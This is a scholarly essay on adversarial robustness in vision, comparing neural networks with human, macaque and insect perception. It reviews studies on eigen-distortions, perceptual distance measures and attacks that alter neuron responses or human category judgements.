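A photograph can change in far too many directions to test them one by one. Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, tested only the two that should be most extreme. For a model of vision and a photograph, they computed the changes of a given length that the model responds to most and least. These are the *eigen-distortions*, the eigenvectors of JᵀJ with the largest and smallest eigenvalues.

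The matrix is too large to store, but a computer can easily multiply it by an image. To find the most noticeable distortion, Berardino and colleagues started with random noise, multiplied it by JᵀJ, scaled the result to length 1, and repeated. Each round stretches the part along the most sensitive direction more than any other part, until almost nothing else is left. In the example of the stroke and the lamp, one multiplication turns (1, 1) into (100, 0.01). To find the least noticeable distortion, they subtracted the largest eigenvalue from the diagonal of the matrix and followed the same steps.

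People then saw the original photograph and a distorted copy for one second each and said which looked more distorted. Berardino and colleagues varied the strength of the distortion to find the level at which people were right 75% of the time. If a model resembles human vision, its "least noticeable" distortion should have to be much stronger than its "most noticeable" one to reach that threshold. For comparison, the researchers included a model that is equally sensitive in every direction, as an ℓ2 budget assumes.

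Four of the models imitated the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and the cortex. Berardino and colleagues fitted the full version, which had only 12 parameters, and a conventional network with 436,908 parameters to the same human ratings of distorted pictures. On ratings held back from the fitting, the large network did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.86 against 0.82. But the small model was much better at predicting people's thresholds for noticing the changes to which each model was most and least sensitive.

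The early layers of VGG16, a network trained to recognise objects, matched people better than its later layers did. The changes that the later layers responded to least were generally easier for people to see than the changes that the early layers responded to least. Berardino and colleagues suggest that the later layers may have learned to ignore too much.

The experiment used only six photographs, with 10 viewers for VGG16 and 19 for the other models. It also measured whether viewers noticed a change, whereas adversarial robustness concerns whether the change alters what they call the image. A viewer can see that a photograph of a dog has become blotchy and still call it a dog. A perceiver's internal responses f could therefore be very sensitive, as measured by JᵀJ, while its answers remained perfectly robust.

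Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025), in *MAME*, adjusted the size of image changes according to viewers' answers. Eight people saw an original and an altered photograph for a fifth of a second each, then one of the two again, and said which it was. The program made the change smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after a mistake. The changes were guided by features from three depths of an adversarially trained network. When all the changes had been adjusted to be equally hard to see, those guided by early-layer features had more contrast than those guided by later-layer features, so people evidently tolerated larger physical changes of one kind than of another.

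Viewers' thresholds also depended on where they were looking. Moving the pictures from 4 to 12 degrees away from the point of gaze raised thresholds by about 40% for early and intermediate features. It raised them by about 13% for the deepest features, for which no two positions differed significantly. A measure of size that matches human vision would therefore have to account for the viewer's gaze as well as the image.

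### Which directions networks respond to

Feather and colleagues compared standard and adversarially trained versions of the networks AlexNet and ResNet-50. For each of 100 photographs, they searched for the two distortions that best separated the models' sensitivities. The standard networks were more sensitive to a distortion that looked like unstructured noise, while most layers of the adversarially trained networks were more sensitive to smooth changes in patches of colour, or to shading around edges.

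Adversarial training limits perturbations equally in all directions, but it evidently changes the balance of sensitivity between directions as well as reducing sensitivity overall. Training on pictures with misleading textures left the two networks' sensitivities largely unchanged. Feather and colleagues did not measure which of the distortions people notice more, so their study does not show whether adversarial training made the balance more like that of humans.

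Networks can also react too little. In *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025), people began to see a change in contrast at about level 6 on the study's scale, but the image-processing part of one large model responded hardly more to level 20 than to level 5. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (2025) reports that vision models tend to be less sensitive than people to faint contrast, and that their sensitivity varies irregularly between coarse and fine patterns. DINOv2, a network trained without labels, resembled people most closely.

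In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) studied 14 standard networks that neuroscientists use to predict brain activity. They used brain scans of four people who had viewed 1,000 photographs, and fitted a weighted sum of each network's outputs to the activity in areas that respond to faces, bodies or scenes. All 14 networks predicted this activity about equally well.

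Equally accurate models might have found the same features. To check, McNeal and Ratan Murty examined whether different models respond to the same directions of change in an image. They computed J for each model's predicted activity at 50 points in a brain area. Because J has 50 rows, the prediction can respond to at most 50 independent directions. In a 224 by 224 colour image, that leaves at least 150,478 independent directions in which a small step has, to a first approximation, no effect on the prediction.

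The models' most sensitive directions were nearly at right angles to each other, with a similarity close to 0 on a scale where 1 means identical. A perturbation that strongly changed one model's prediction had little effect on the others. So at most one of these models can correctly predict which small change would affect the brain area most, and perhaps none does.

Adversarially trained networks shared more sensitive directions with one another. Larger perturbations designed with these networks also made sense to viewers. Those aimed at the face area made pictures look more or less face-like, and some aimed at the scene area turned people into parts of the background. McNeal and Ratan Murty conclude that such networks better capture the brain's sensitive directions.

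That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The adversarially trained networks all had the same design, ResNet-50, which could account for some of the overlap between them. Nobody showed the new pictures to a person in a scanner, and McNeal and Ratan Murty say their predictions still need such a test. In an earlier conference abstract, *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models*, McNeal, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025) report that adversarial training made the networks worse at predicting brain activity. Using fewer of a network's features for the prediction improved robustness without this loss.

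### Patterns of response in monkeys

The directions described so far are patterns of change in an image. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) worked with patterns of change in the activity of neurons. They recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain pathway that recognises objects, in three macaques. A typical experiment used about ten recording sites, each of which picked up several neurons. A direction here specifies how much the activity at each site should rise relative to the others. For example, one direction might raise activity at site 3 and leave the other nine sites unchanged.

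On the first day, the monkeys looked at natural photographs, and overnight the researchers fitted an adversarially trained network to the recordings. They used the network to alter new photographs so that each would push the neurons in a chosen direction while limiting side effects in other directions. The next day, they showed the monkeys the original and altered photographs and measured the difference.

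They measured the push in units of σ, the standard deviation of a site's responses to natural photographs. Four σ covers about 95% of a site's normal range. For the same limit on side effects, the network predicted pushes ranging from about 4σ in the hardest target directions to about 10σ in the easiest. The monkeys' neurons typically moved by 2.7σ, less than predicted, but the order of the targets from easy to hard was largely as predicted.

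In three of the four experiments on this point, Gaziv and colleagues chose the eight targets that looked easiest and the two that looked hardest, which makes a rough ordering easier to get right. In the fourth, they sampled ten targets uniformly from the whole range. The network also predicted that no fixed perturbation would work on every photograph, so each photograph needed its own perturbation.

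J converts a change in the input into a change in the responses. If J is diag(10, 0.1) for the stroke and the lamp, raising the first response by 1 takes a step of only 0.1 in the stroke, while raising the second by 1 takes a step of 10 in the lamp. But Gaziv and colleagues limited the side effects in the neurons, and their search did not penalise large changes to the image. A target could therefore be hard to reach because the neurons' activity tends to rise and fall together, even if the neurons are very sensitive to the image. The experiment shows that images can produce some activity patterns in a real visual system more easily than others, but not which changes to an image a monkey is most sensitive to.

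### Robustness by a better measure

People who think intelligence requires robustness can accept that a good perceiver is more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. They can reply that adversarial examples are troubling because networks are sensitive in the wrong directions, and that the only mistake was measuring changes by their length.

The example of the stroke and the lamp shows what they have in mind. Write M for the perceiver's matrix diag(100, 0.01), and imagine a network with the matrix N = diag(0.01, 100). The network reacts to the lamp as strongly as the perceiver reacts to the stroke, and it barely registers the stroke. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can cause a response of at most 5 in either of them, so this test cannot tell the good reader from the bad one. Comparing their responses to the same step does:

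max over δ of (δᵀNδ / δᵀMδ) = 100 / 0.01 = 10,000.

A change in the lamp that the perceiver barely notices causes a response of length 100 in the network. Feather and colleagues describe earlier work that used the same ratio to find the distortions on which two models differ most.

For larger changes, a defender can replace length with a distance D that reflects perception or the task. An agent is then robust if its answer is correct for

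every altered input x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ τ,

where τ is the new budget. This removes the objection about the letters, because a suitable D puts an F far from an E and close to the same F under a dimmer lamp.

Some evidence suggests that ℓ2 length is too crude a guide for training as well. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2026) searched for the largest image changes that a network ignores, measured either in the pixels or in the network's deeper layers. They then asked 25 people and several other networks to identify the resulting pictures. For a network trained against ℓ2 attacks, the pictures were fairly easy to identify when the search had maximized the change in pixels, but much harder when it had maximized the change in a deep layer. For a standard network, the trend was the opposite. Training with pixel distances seems to have made the pixel changes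 that the network ignores more like those that people ignore, without doing the same for changes in texture or pose.

The answer now depends on the choice of D. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) makes a similar point about comparing networks, where researchers first have to specify which perturbations count. Some choices make the necessity claim empty. If D comes from the agent's own responses, a change counts as small when the agent barely responds to it, and almost any system is robust by that standard. For example, GoogLeNet responded strongly to the altered panda, so the change was large by its own measure.

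If we instead measure the size of a change by human perception, the claim becomes testable, but it has the odd implication that intelligence requires sharing our blind spots. A bird that sees a contrast in plumage invisible to us, and correctly concludes that it is looking at a different species, would be reacting to a change of size zero. A defender of the claim could give each species its own measure, but would then need a way to determine that measure without simply looking at what the animal responds to.

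D could be defined by the task, so that two inputs are close if they call for the same answer. But Tramèr and colleagues proved that building such a distance is as hard as solving the task. The restated claim would also require an intelligent agent to answer correctly on every input that calls for the same answer. Such an agent would never make a mistake, and no animal or machine needs to be infallible to be intelligent. If the defender requires correct answers only in most cases, the claim becomes that intelligent perceivers are usually right, which is close to a truism and is also true of networks that fail only under attack.

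A distance need not come from anyone's answers, however. Ohayon, Fiquet and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data*, derive one from unlabelled photographs. They train a network to remove noise from pictures, add noise to the two pictures they want to compare, and measure how differently the network errs on them over a range of noise levels. In the simplest case, where the data follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ, the distance is

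D(x, x′) = √((x − x′)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − x′)).

A difference counts more in directions where the data vary little. If the stroke normally varied by 0.1 and the lamp by 10, Σ would be diag(0.01, 100) and Σ⁻¹ would be diag(100, 0.01), which is the perceiver's matrix in the example. On real photographs, the distance predicted human similarity judgements about as well as, or better than, the best measures trained on such judgements.

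This partly answers the charge of circularity. The distance requires much knowledge of what pictures look like, but not labels or a competent perceiver to supply the right answers. Other perceptual distances rely more on an existing perceiver. *JLD* (2026) describes one derived from a network's Jacobian, the matrix J. Ten people judged which of two distorted pictures was closer to an original, in cases where existing measures disagreed. The new distance agreed with the majority in 24 of 28 cases, and DISTS, an older measure, in 14 of 26. The new distance works only because its network already responds to pictures somewhat as people do.

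But a distance based on what is usual in photographs still doesn't measure importance. Ohayon and colleagues' distance is especially sensitive to small changes in smooth images, such as a clear blue sky, because any grain there is unusual. Yet the picture shows a sky with or without the grain. A short stroke that turns one word into another can be much less conspicuous than grain and matter much more. The defender should therefore require an agent to withstand only changes that are small by some measure that doesn't depend on the agent and that leave the right answer unchanged.

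With both conditions, the necessity claim has content without requiring infallibility, and a reader who notices the stroke in an E no longer counts as failing. The claim still lacks a reason why an intelligent agent could not fail on a few changes that almost never occur unless someone searches for them. A broadly capable machine would refute the restated claim, just as it would the original, if it changed its answer after a change that people cannot see and that makes no difference to the task.

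## Are people and monkeys really insensitive to small changes?

The argument from animals assumes that very small changes to an image don't alter what a person or an animal sees. Researchers have tested this most closely on people and macaques. The assumption holds well for changes designed to fool standard networks, but much less well for changes designed with better models of primate vision.

### Why nobody can attack a brain directly

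A white-box attack requires knowing how strongly each input value affects the response, and nobody can read this from a living brain. An experimenter can only change the picture and see whether the response changes. A random change to a 224 by 224 colour image typically has 1/388 of the effect of the best change of the same length.

Suppose the best change would shift a neuron's response by as much as it varies by chance between showings. The experimenter would need about 388², or 150,000, showings to distinguish the effect of a single random change from chance. Testing only that one direction would take more than eight hours at five pictures a second.

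To test people and monkeys, researchers attack a network and show them the resulting pictures. Changes made for one network often fool others, so they might fool a brain too. A successful attack shows that people can be fooled this way, but a failed one is only weak evidence that they are robust, because a better model of human vision might have produced a picture that fooled them.

### Attacks made for standard networks

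In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues made the task hard enough to reveal small effects. They showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by ten random patterns that cut short the brain's processing of the picture. People then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The researchers had visibly changed some of the photographs, by up to 32 on a 0–255 scale for each pixel value, to make ten networks choose the wrong label. They also blurred the networks' input towards the edges, as the eye does.

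Any added pattern could cause mistakes by spoiling the picture, so the researchers also tested each perturbation upside down as a control. In the cat and dog sessions, 22 of 35 people were less accurate with the upright perturbations than with the inverted ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the same design and number of people, and estimates that the attack raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points. The perturbations also pushed people towards a particular answer. When people had to choose between "cat" and "dog" for a picture that showed neither animal but had been altered towards "dog", they picked "dog" more than half the time.

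With no time limit, people generally named the altered photographs correctly. Elsayed and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The brain's many feedback connections, which these networks lack, may correct errors if given enough time. Or people may still be highly vulnerable, but to changes that an attack on such networks doesn't find. In a version of the cat and dog test with unlimited viewing, Veerabadran and colleagues found that people still made errors on 13.5% of the attacked photographs and 8.9% of the controls. They acknowledge that some perturbations may simply have covered up telling details.

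In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess how a network had labelled an image. In five of their eight experiments, the images were strange patterns that a program had evolved to get a confident label. When 200 people chose between the network's label and a random one, they picked the network's 74% of the time. When all 48 labels were on the screen, 88% of people agreed with the network more often than chance.

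That last figure overstates how much people agreed with the network. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) points out that two matches out of 48 were enough to count as better than chance. By the same method, 45% of blindfolded people would have counted as agreeing with the network. The average person matched the network on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% for guessing, and none of the 335 people who did this version of the task matched it on as many as half.

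Dujmović and colleagues also ran the task on ten of the images using labels that were harder to tell apart. For example, the network had labelled a glowing orange curve "volcano", so they offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives. Agreement with the network was 49.8% with random alternatives but fell to 28.5% with these, where guessing would give 25%. People had evidently been matching colours and simple shapes to the labels they were given.

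Neither result is much evidence of whether people are robust, because guessing a label for a strange pattern is different from misreading an ordinary picture. Zhou and Firestone ran a closer test with altered handwritten digits, asking people which other digit a network had mistaken each one for. People were right 16% of the time, compared with 11% by chance, but they could still see the original digit.

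Veerabadran and colleagues looked for effects too small to change what people call a picture. People could look at two altered copies of the same photograph for as long as they liked. For example, one copy of a photograph of an omelette might be changed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and people had to say which looked more like a cat. The largest change to any pixel value was between 2/255 and 16/255.

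At 2/255, people chose the predicted copy 52% of the time. A network that the researchers had not used to make the pictures chose it 85.3% of the time. If viewers guessed at random whenever the change didn't influence them, it influenced people on 4% of trials and the network on about 71%. The effect on human perception is tiny, but with 389 participants it was statistically reliable, and it grew with the size of the change. People's choices changed when the question did, so they weren't just choosing the more distorted copy. Yet when they saw a single altered picture and had to say what it showed, they made few mistakes even at 16/255.

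In another experiment, people compared attacks from two kinds of network that were about equally accurate. They preferred the pictures from the network that relied more on shape, whose perturbations contained more edges. So people can seem more or less sensitive depending on which network the attack comes from.

*Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) tested larger changes to pictures of faces, with ℓ2 lengths of about 21 to 43. The team recorded from face-selective neurons in two macaques and also asked people to sort the pictures. Attacks made for a group of standard networks had essentially no effect on the neurons or on people's answers, even when the changes were easy to see. Methods that added features of the target face worked better. At the largest size, a program that translates human faces into monkey faces made the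 neurons respond as if to a monkey for 21% of the human pictures. Blending a similar human face into the monkey pictures made the neurons respond as if to a human for 69% of them. Both methods, however, partly added the new face to the picture.

### Attacking neurons in a monkey

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, improved their model of the brain while they were attacking it. They recorded from 21 sites in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex, which supports object recognition. Their procedure had four steps:

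1. They took a ResNet-50 that had undergone adversarial training and gave it 21 new outputs, one for each site, with random weights.
2. For each site, they searched for the change to a photograph, within a given ℓ2 length, that would raise or lower the matching output most.
3. They showed the monkey the original and altered photographs in random order for about five hours, each for a tenth of a second, and counted the neurons' electrical spikes.
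4. They adjusted the whole network to fit the recorded responses, then repeated the search the next day with new photographs.

The experiment lasted six days. For changes of length 1, the attacks on the sixth day changed the neurons' responses 2.7 times as much as the attacks on the second day. A researcher who had stopped early would have thought the neurons were much more stable.

Spikes per second and network outputs have different units, so Guo and colleagues divided each shift by σ, the standard deviation of the same site's responses to many ordinary photographs:

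sensitivity = average over photographs of ( max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |r(x + δ) − r(x)| ) / σ,

where r is the response of a site in the brain or of a unit in a network. In a standard ResNet-50, attacks moved the units near the output by more than ten times σ on average. The monkey's neurons were about ten times less sensitive, as one would expect if primate vision is robust. But two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the neurons.

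The gap between the neurons and those two networks is probably larger than measured. The networks faced white-box attacks, with the best result taken from 100 searches, while the neurons faced attacks made with an imperfect copy of them. The scoring was also cautious, because shifts opposite to the predicted direction counted against the total. However, the recordings came from a single animal, and each site picks up several neurons, whose combined activity may be steadier than that of a single neuron.

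Small changes could even reverse a neuron's apparent preferences. One site responded weakly to dogs, but a change of length 2.5 made it respond to pictures of dogs as strongly as to its preferred category. On average, this took a change of length about 4. At length 10, pictures from the sites' least preferred categories produced 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their preferred categories. The altered pictures usually didn't look like anything from the preferred category.

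Changes of length 1, which are smaller than turning a single black pixel white, also affected the neurons' responses. To test whether people could see changes this small, Guo and colleagues showed 50 people two pictures in quick succession and asked if they were identical. People were right 51% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They scored 97.4% when the two pictures were obviously different, so they were paying attention. They saw each picture for only a tenth of a second, however, and might have noticed more with a longer look.

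### How stable perception could rest on sensitive neurons

Guo and colleagues call it an apparent paradox that perception seems so stable when the neurons that support recognition are this sensitive. They suggest that recognition may be less robust than it seems, or that the brain may correct the errors, either across many neurons in the same area or at a later stage.

Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) reply in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)* that there is no paradox. Robust individual neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system. There would be a paradox only if a few neurons determined an object's category. They assume that the monkey still recognised the dogs, in which case its brain must have been using a broader pattern of activity.

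A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a decision depends on the average of n neurons that respond to the same kind of object. Each neuron has one image direction that affects it most, and a step of length 1 in that direction shifts its response by g. If these n directions are at right angles to one another, the largest shift that a step of length 1 can cause in the average is

√(n · g²) / n = g/√n.

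The average of 100 neurons is ten times harder to move than any one of them. A real change of object moves all the neurons together, so it still has its full effect on the average. But averaging would give no protection if all the neurons were most sensitive to the same direction.

The explanation therefore requires different neurons to be fragile in different directions. Gaziv and colleagues' 2025 experiment suggests that they are, because its altered photographs changed the responses of chosen sites and had little effect on the others. Gaziv and colleagues add that many different states of the inferior temporal cortex may correspond to the same percept, a property they call *degeneracy*. The altered photographs looked almost unchanged even when they drove neurons beyond their natural range, but the team left the effect on perception for future work.

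Averaging over neurons protects less against a change that pushes many of them the same way. Someone who wanted to change the monkey's decision would look for such a change, but Guo and colleagues attacked one site at a time, so we don't know how small it could be. We also don't know whether their attacks affected what the monkey saw, since it only had to keep its eyes on a dot.

Another possible explanation is that neurons respond slightly differently each time the same picture is shown. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) reports that adding such noise to networks made them more resistant to attacks on both images and sounds. The noise made the responses to clean and attacked inputs overlap, so later stages of the network could not easily tell them apart. There was also a trade-off between robustness and accuracy on clean inputs, presumably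 because the noise blurs useful differences too.

Networks can apparently learn some robustness from the brain. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* describes earlier work in which researchers made networks' responses more like recordings from the inferior temporal cortex. The networks became more robust, and their answers became more like people's. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* also finds that guiding networks with neural data makes them more robust. This fits Guo and colleagues' measurements, in which the monkey's neurons were more fragile than robust networks but not more fragile than standard ones.

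Those measurements also weaken a common test of brain models. McNeal and Ratan Murty reason that if people can't see a change, a model of the brain should not change its predictions either. They used changes of length 5, which people could not detect in a pilot test, but the monkey's neurons responded to even smaller changes. The test may still be fair for models of brain scans, because a scan averages over many neurons.

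### Changing what people see

The other possibility was that recognition itself is less robust than it seems. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested this in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* by attacking adversarially trained networks and showing people the resulting pictures. They used photographs in nine categories, including dogs, frogs, birds and crabs. The 119 participants saw pictures for a fifth of a second each, then chose one of the nine labels without a time limit.

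The researchers altered the photographs with several versions of ResNet-50. Changes made with a standard network had almost no effect on people, as in earlier studies. The most effective changes came from a version trained to resist changes of up to length 3. When this version was used to make changes of length 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original photograph. Showing the pictures for 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect doesn't depend on a very brief glimpse.

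In a second experiment, the researchers chose the new answer in advance. At length 30, people gave that answer 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The attack also worked on pictures from social media and elsewhere online (55%) and on pure noise (70%). Blending in a real photograph from the target category, within the same limit, had no measurable effect.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo call these changes "wormholes", short routes from one percept to a very different one. They compared people with a separately trained copy of the attacked network, because nobody can run a white-box attack on people. People needed changes about twice as large to be equally affected, a much smaller gap than the one between people and standard networks.

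A length of 30 is still a large change by this field's standards. The table shows it on the same scale as other changes.

| ℓ2 length | Change to a 224 by 224 colour image |
|---|---|
| 1 | Moves neurons in a macaque, while people can barely detect it |
| 3.9 | The most that the crocodile conjecture allows (1% of the range per value) |
| 9 | People start to choose the attacker's category more than 10% of the time |
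| 12.2 | The most that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows |
| 19 | Replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple |
| 30 | Changes about 90% of people's answers |
| 49 | The most that Elsayed and colleagues allowed when people had to choose the right label |
| 130 | Typical distance between two ImageNet photographs |

The results therefore don't refute the conjecture that no change of 1% per value could make a person see a crocodile in a picture of bananas. They do refute the broader belief that people are stable under every change of length 30, which seemed plausible because random changes of that length don't affect what people see. The attacks may also have missed more effective changes. Reznik and colleagues found that robust networks predict people's choices less well than other people do, so an attack based on a better model might need a smaller change.

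### Fooled, or looking at a different picture?

These results may mean that human vision is fragile too and that researchers have finally found the right attack. Or the changes may alter what the picture shows, so that a person who now sees a frog instead of a dog is correct.

The fact that the attacks have far more effect than random noise doesn't by itself show that perception is fragile. A stroke that turns an F into an E also has far more effect than noise of the same magnitude, and a reader who then sees an E is not fragile. The failure of blending doesn't settle the matter either, because within the limit, blending can add only a faint copy of the whole target photograph, while an attack can concentrate its changes where they have the most effect.

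Some evidence supports the second reading more directly. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained many networks on CIFAR-10 and reached a robust accuracy of 74% at 8/255, a record at the time. They predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, based on how it rose with network size and training data. They then asked a small group of people to label attacked pictures that had fooled their best network, and estimated that people would also get about 90% of all the attacked pictures right.

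Bartoldson and colleagues argue that the missing 10% arises because about one attacked picture in ten no longer fits its original label, so even a perfect viewer would seem to get it wrong. Similarly, *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports attacks within 8/255 that led both a robust model and most people to identify a house as a road and the sea as a mountain. Standard benchmarks count these answers from the model as errors.

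But the same evidence is compatible with fragility. If people and robust networks share a weakness, an attack on the networks will fool people too, and both will give the same wrong answer. Bartoldson and colleagues describe their pictures in both ways. They mainly argue that the pictures are invalid, but in one caption they describe them as "showing brittleness in human visual perception".

The main disagreement is over what makes an answer correct. If the correct answer is whatever people say without a time limit, people as a group can't be wrong, and the first reading is false by definition. If it is whatever was photographed, every changed answer is a mistake, even when an editor has pasted a pineapple over a goldfinch and the viewer says "pineapple", which is absurd. Elsayed and colleagues didn't have to choose between these definitions because people without a time limit still gave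 the original answer, so the hurried viewers were wrong under both. They warned that anyone trying to fool unhurried people would need a better standard of correctness than human labels.

The design of Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo's experiment adds to the uncertainty. People had to choose one of nine labels, so someone who saw a dog with the skin of a frog could not say so. The researchers also combined many people's answers, though only two people labeled some of the pictures. Their results don't show whether a particular person was fooled by a picture when others were not.

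If people were fooled, the claim that intelligence requires robustness is false at a budget of 30, because people are our clearest example of intelligent beings. If the changes instead altered what the pictures show, neither people nor a network that changes its answer on the same pictures has failed. None of these experiments gives a clear case of a person misnaming an ordinary photograph at the much smaller budgets in the panda example and the crocodile conjecture.

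### An experiment on one observer

An adversarial attack on one person could help separate the two readings, because other people could then check that person's answer. In the closest existing work, *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated images of handwritten digits that different people read differently, such as digits near the boundary between 3 and 7. They collected 116,715 judgements from 246 people. A network adjusted to one person's answers predicted that person's later answers about 5 percentage points better than a network adjusted to the whole group.

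The researchers then brought 18 people into the laboratory. Each gave 500 answers, which was enough to fit a personal network. For each pair of people, the researchers generated about 180 new digits that one person's network classified as, say, a 3 and the other's as a 7. The share of images on which the two people split between the two target digits, in either order, rose by about 3 percentage points from the first round. Among those images, the share on which each person gave the intended answer rose by about 12 points. The experiment shows that a few hundred answers are enough for researchers to learn something about how one person differs from another, and to use it. It does not show that a small change can make someone misread a clear picture, because Wei and colleagues made these digits ambiguous from the start.

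A decisive experiment could combine this with the procedure that Guo and colleagues used on the monkey. They suggest an iterative test of this kind on perception. Researchers would fit a robust network to one person's answers, search for small changes to clear photographs that should alter those answers, show the person the changed photographs, and refit the network, over many sessions. They would test changes of several lengths, from 1 to 30. Other people would see the same pictures, and the first person would later see them again, with unlimited time to describe them in their own words.

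An observer who saw a frog was fooled if everyone else still saw a dog, or if the observer went back to "dog" after a longer look. If everyone saw a frog and kept seeing it, the change probably turned the picture into one of a frog, but people might all share the same weakness.

Invented categories could rule that out, because the researchers would know the correct answer without asking anyone. They could choose a pattern m and make two kinds of picture from a plain grey background, one by adding m and the other by subtracting it. Each picture would also get random noise, drawn from a normal distribution. If we measure everything in units of the noise's standard deviation, and x is a picture's difference from plain grey, the evidence for the first kind over the second is

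log odds = 2 m·x.

Let m have a length of 10. For pictures of the first kind, the log odds are then 200 on average, give or take about 20. A change of length 5 can lower them by at most 2 × 10 × 5 = 100, so the first kind remains overwhelmingly more likely after any such change. A trained observer who had always sorted these pictures correctly but now gave the other answer would be wrong, and we could not explain the error by saying that the change had turned the picture into one of the second kind.

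A search that found nothing would also be more informative if researchers ran the same search on a standard network, with the same number of trials, similar noise added to the network's answers and no access to its internal workings. If the search fooled the network with changes of length 1 but could not fool a person with changes of length 6, the limits of the method would no longer be a good explanation for the difference. Researchers could also run the experiment on a macaque trained to report what it sees, and use electrodes to check whether an attack that changes the activity of its neurons also changes its decision.

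## What is known about simpler animals

The argument from animals depends on creatures such as rats and honeybees being robust, but nobody appears to have published a direct adversarial test on a live insect, fish, bird or rodent. Researchers have recently attacked a model of the fruit fly's visual system, but they have not shown the adversarial inputs to a live fly. The rest of the evidence is indirect and mixed.

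### Reliable behaviour in a noisy world

A fruit fly has large wings for its weight, so even a light wind turns it off course. According to *From Photons to Behaviors*, the turn makes the whole scene slide across the fly's eyes, and the fly steers back until the sliding stops.

Rats cope with more complicated changes. In *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network*, Muratore, Alemi and Zoccolan (2025) reanalysed three earlier studies in which rats had learned to tell objects apart. In one, the experimenters covered the objects with masks with randomly placed transparent holes, and the rats' accuracy fell only slightly. In another, rats that knew a three-lobed object had to judge randomly distorted versions of it, drawn either solid or in outline. They gave the same answer to the solid and outline drawings of the same version about 70% of the time,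 although nobody had told them which answers were right.

Muratore and colleagues gave the same tasks to VGG-16, an image-recognition network, and trained a simple classifier on the output of each layer. When the objects changed only in size, position or angle, the middle layers did about as well as the rats. Only the last few layers did as well as the rats on masked and outlined objects. The rats also relied on the same parts of the three-lobed object more consistently across views than the network did, mainly the tips of its lobes.

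Some of this tolerance may come from poor eyesight. Muratore and colleagues found that somewhat earlier layers of VGG-16 matched the rats on the masked objects when the network had been trained on blurred photographs. *Using deep neural networks to evaluate object vision tasks in rats* reaches the more sceptical conclusion that rats recognise objects at a less abstract level than primates do.

But nobody chose the wind or the masks to fool the animal, so coping with them is only weak evidence of adversarial robustness.

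### Motion in still pictures

Some still pictures with repeating gradients from dark to light seem to people to move. *Mechanism for analogous illusory motion perception in flies and humans* (Agrochao, Tanaka and colleagues, 2020) found that fruit flies see this motion too. A fly looking at such a pattern keeps turning, as it would if the pattern were really moving.

Two types of neuron cause the illusion in flies. T4 neurons detect moving edges where the scene gets brighter, and T5 neurons detect moving edges where it gets darker. Both also respond to stationary edges, and in these patterns their responses don't balance, which leaves a false signal of motion. When the researchers silenced both types, the illusion disappeared. Yale Alumni Magazine reports that silencing only T4 made the flies turn the other way, while silencing only T5 made the illusion stronger. People may have a similar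 mechanism, since Agrochao and colleagues changed the strength and direction of the illusion in human viewers by first showing them moving light or dark edges.

Flies also share the *reverse-phi* illusion with people. If a pattern moves in small jumps and swaps black for white at each jump, it seems to move backwards. Leonhardt, Meier and colleagues (2017) traced this to T4 and T5 as well in *Neural mechanisms underlying sensitivity to reverse-phi motion in the fly*. *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images* lists behavioural evidence of motion illusions in monkeys, cats, lions, guppies and zebrafish. *Illusional Perspective across Humans and Bees* describes a search of a large medical database that found only 11 studies of visual illusions in arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders.

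So a simple brain can reliably misperceive a picture in plain view. But this doesn't test adversarial robustness, because the gradient pattern is not a slightly altered version of a scene that the fly sees correctly. A test would have to start with an ordinary scene and find the smallest change that makes the fly turn. The illusions suggest where to look for such a change, because they show which patterns mislead the motion detectors.

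### Signals that work too well

Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, tested which features of an object trigger an animal's response. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill. They pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Male sticklebacks attacked crude lumps with red undersides more than accurate models of a rival that lacked the red.

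Other species exploit such responses. Some orchids resemble female bees so well that males try to mate with them and carry off the pollen. Many animals display large false eyes that make them look more threatening to predators.

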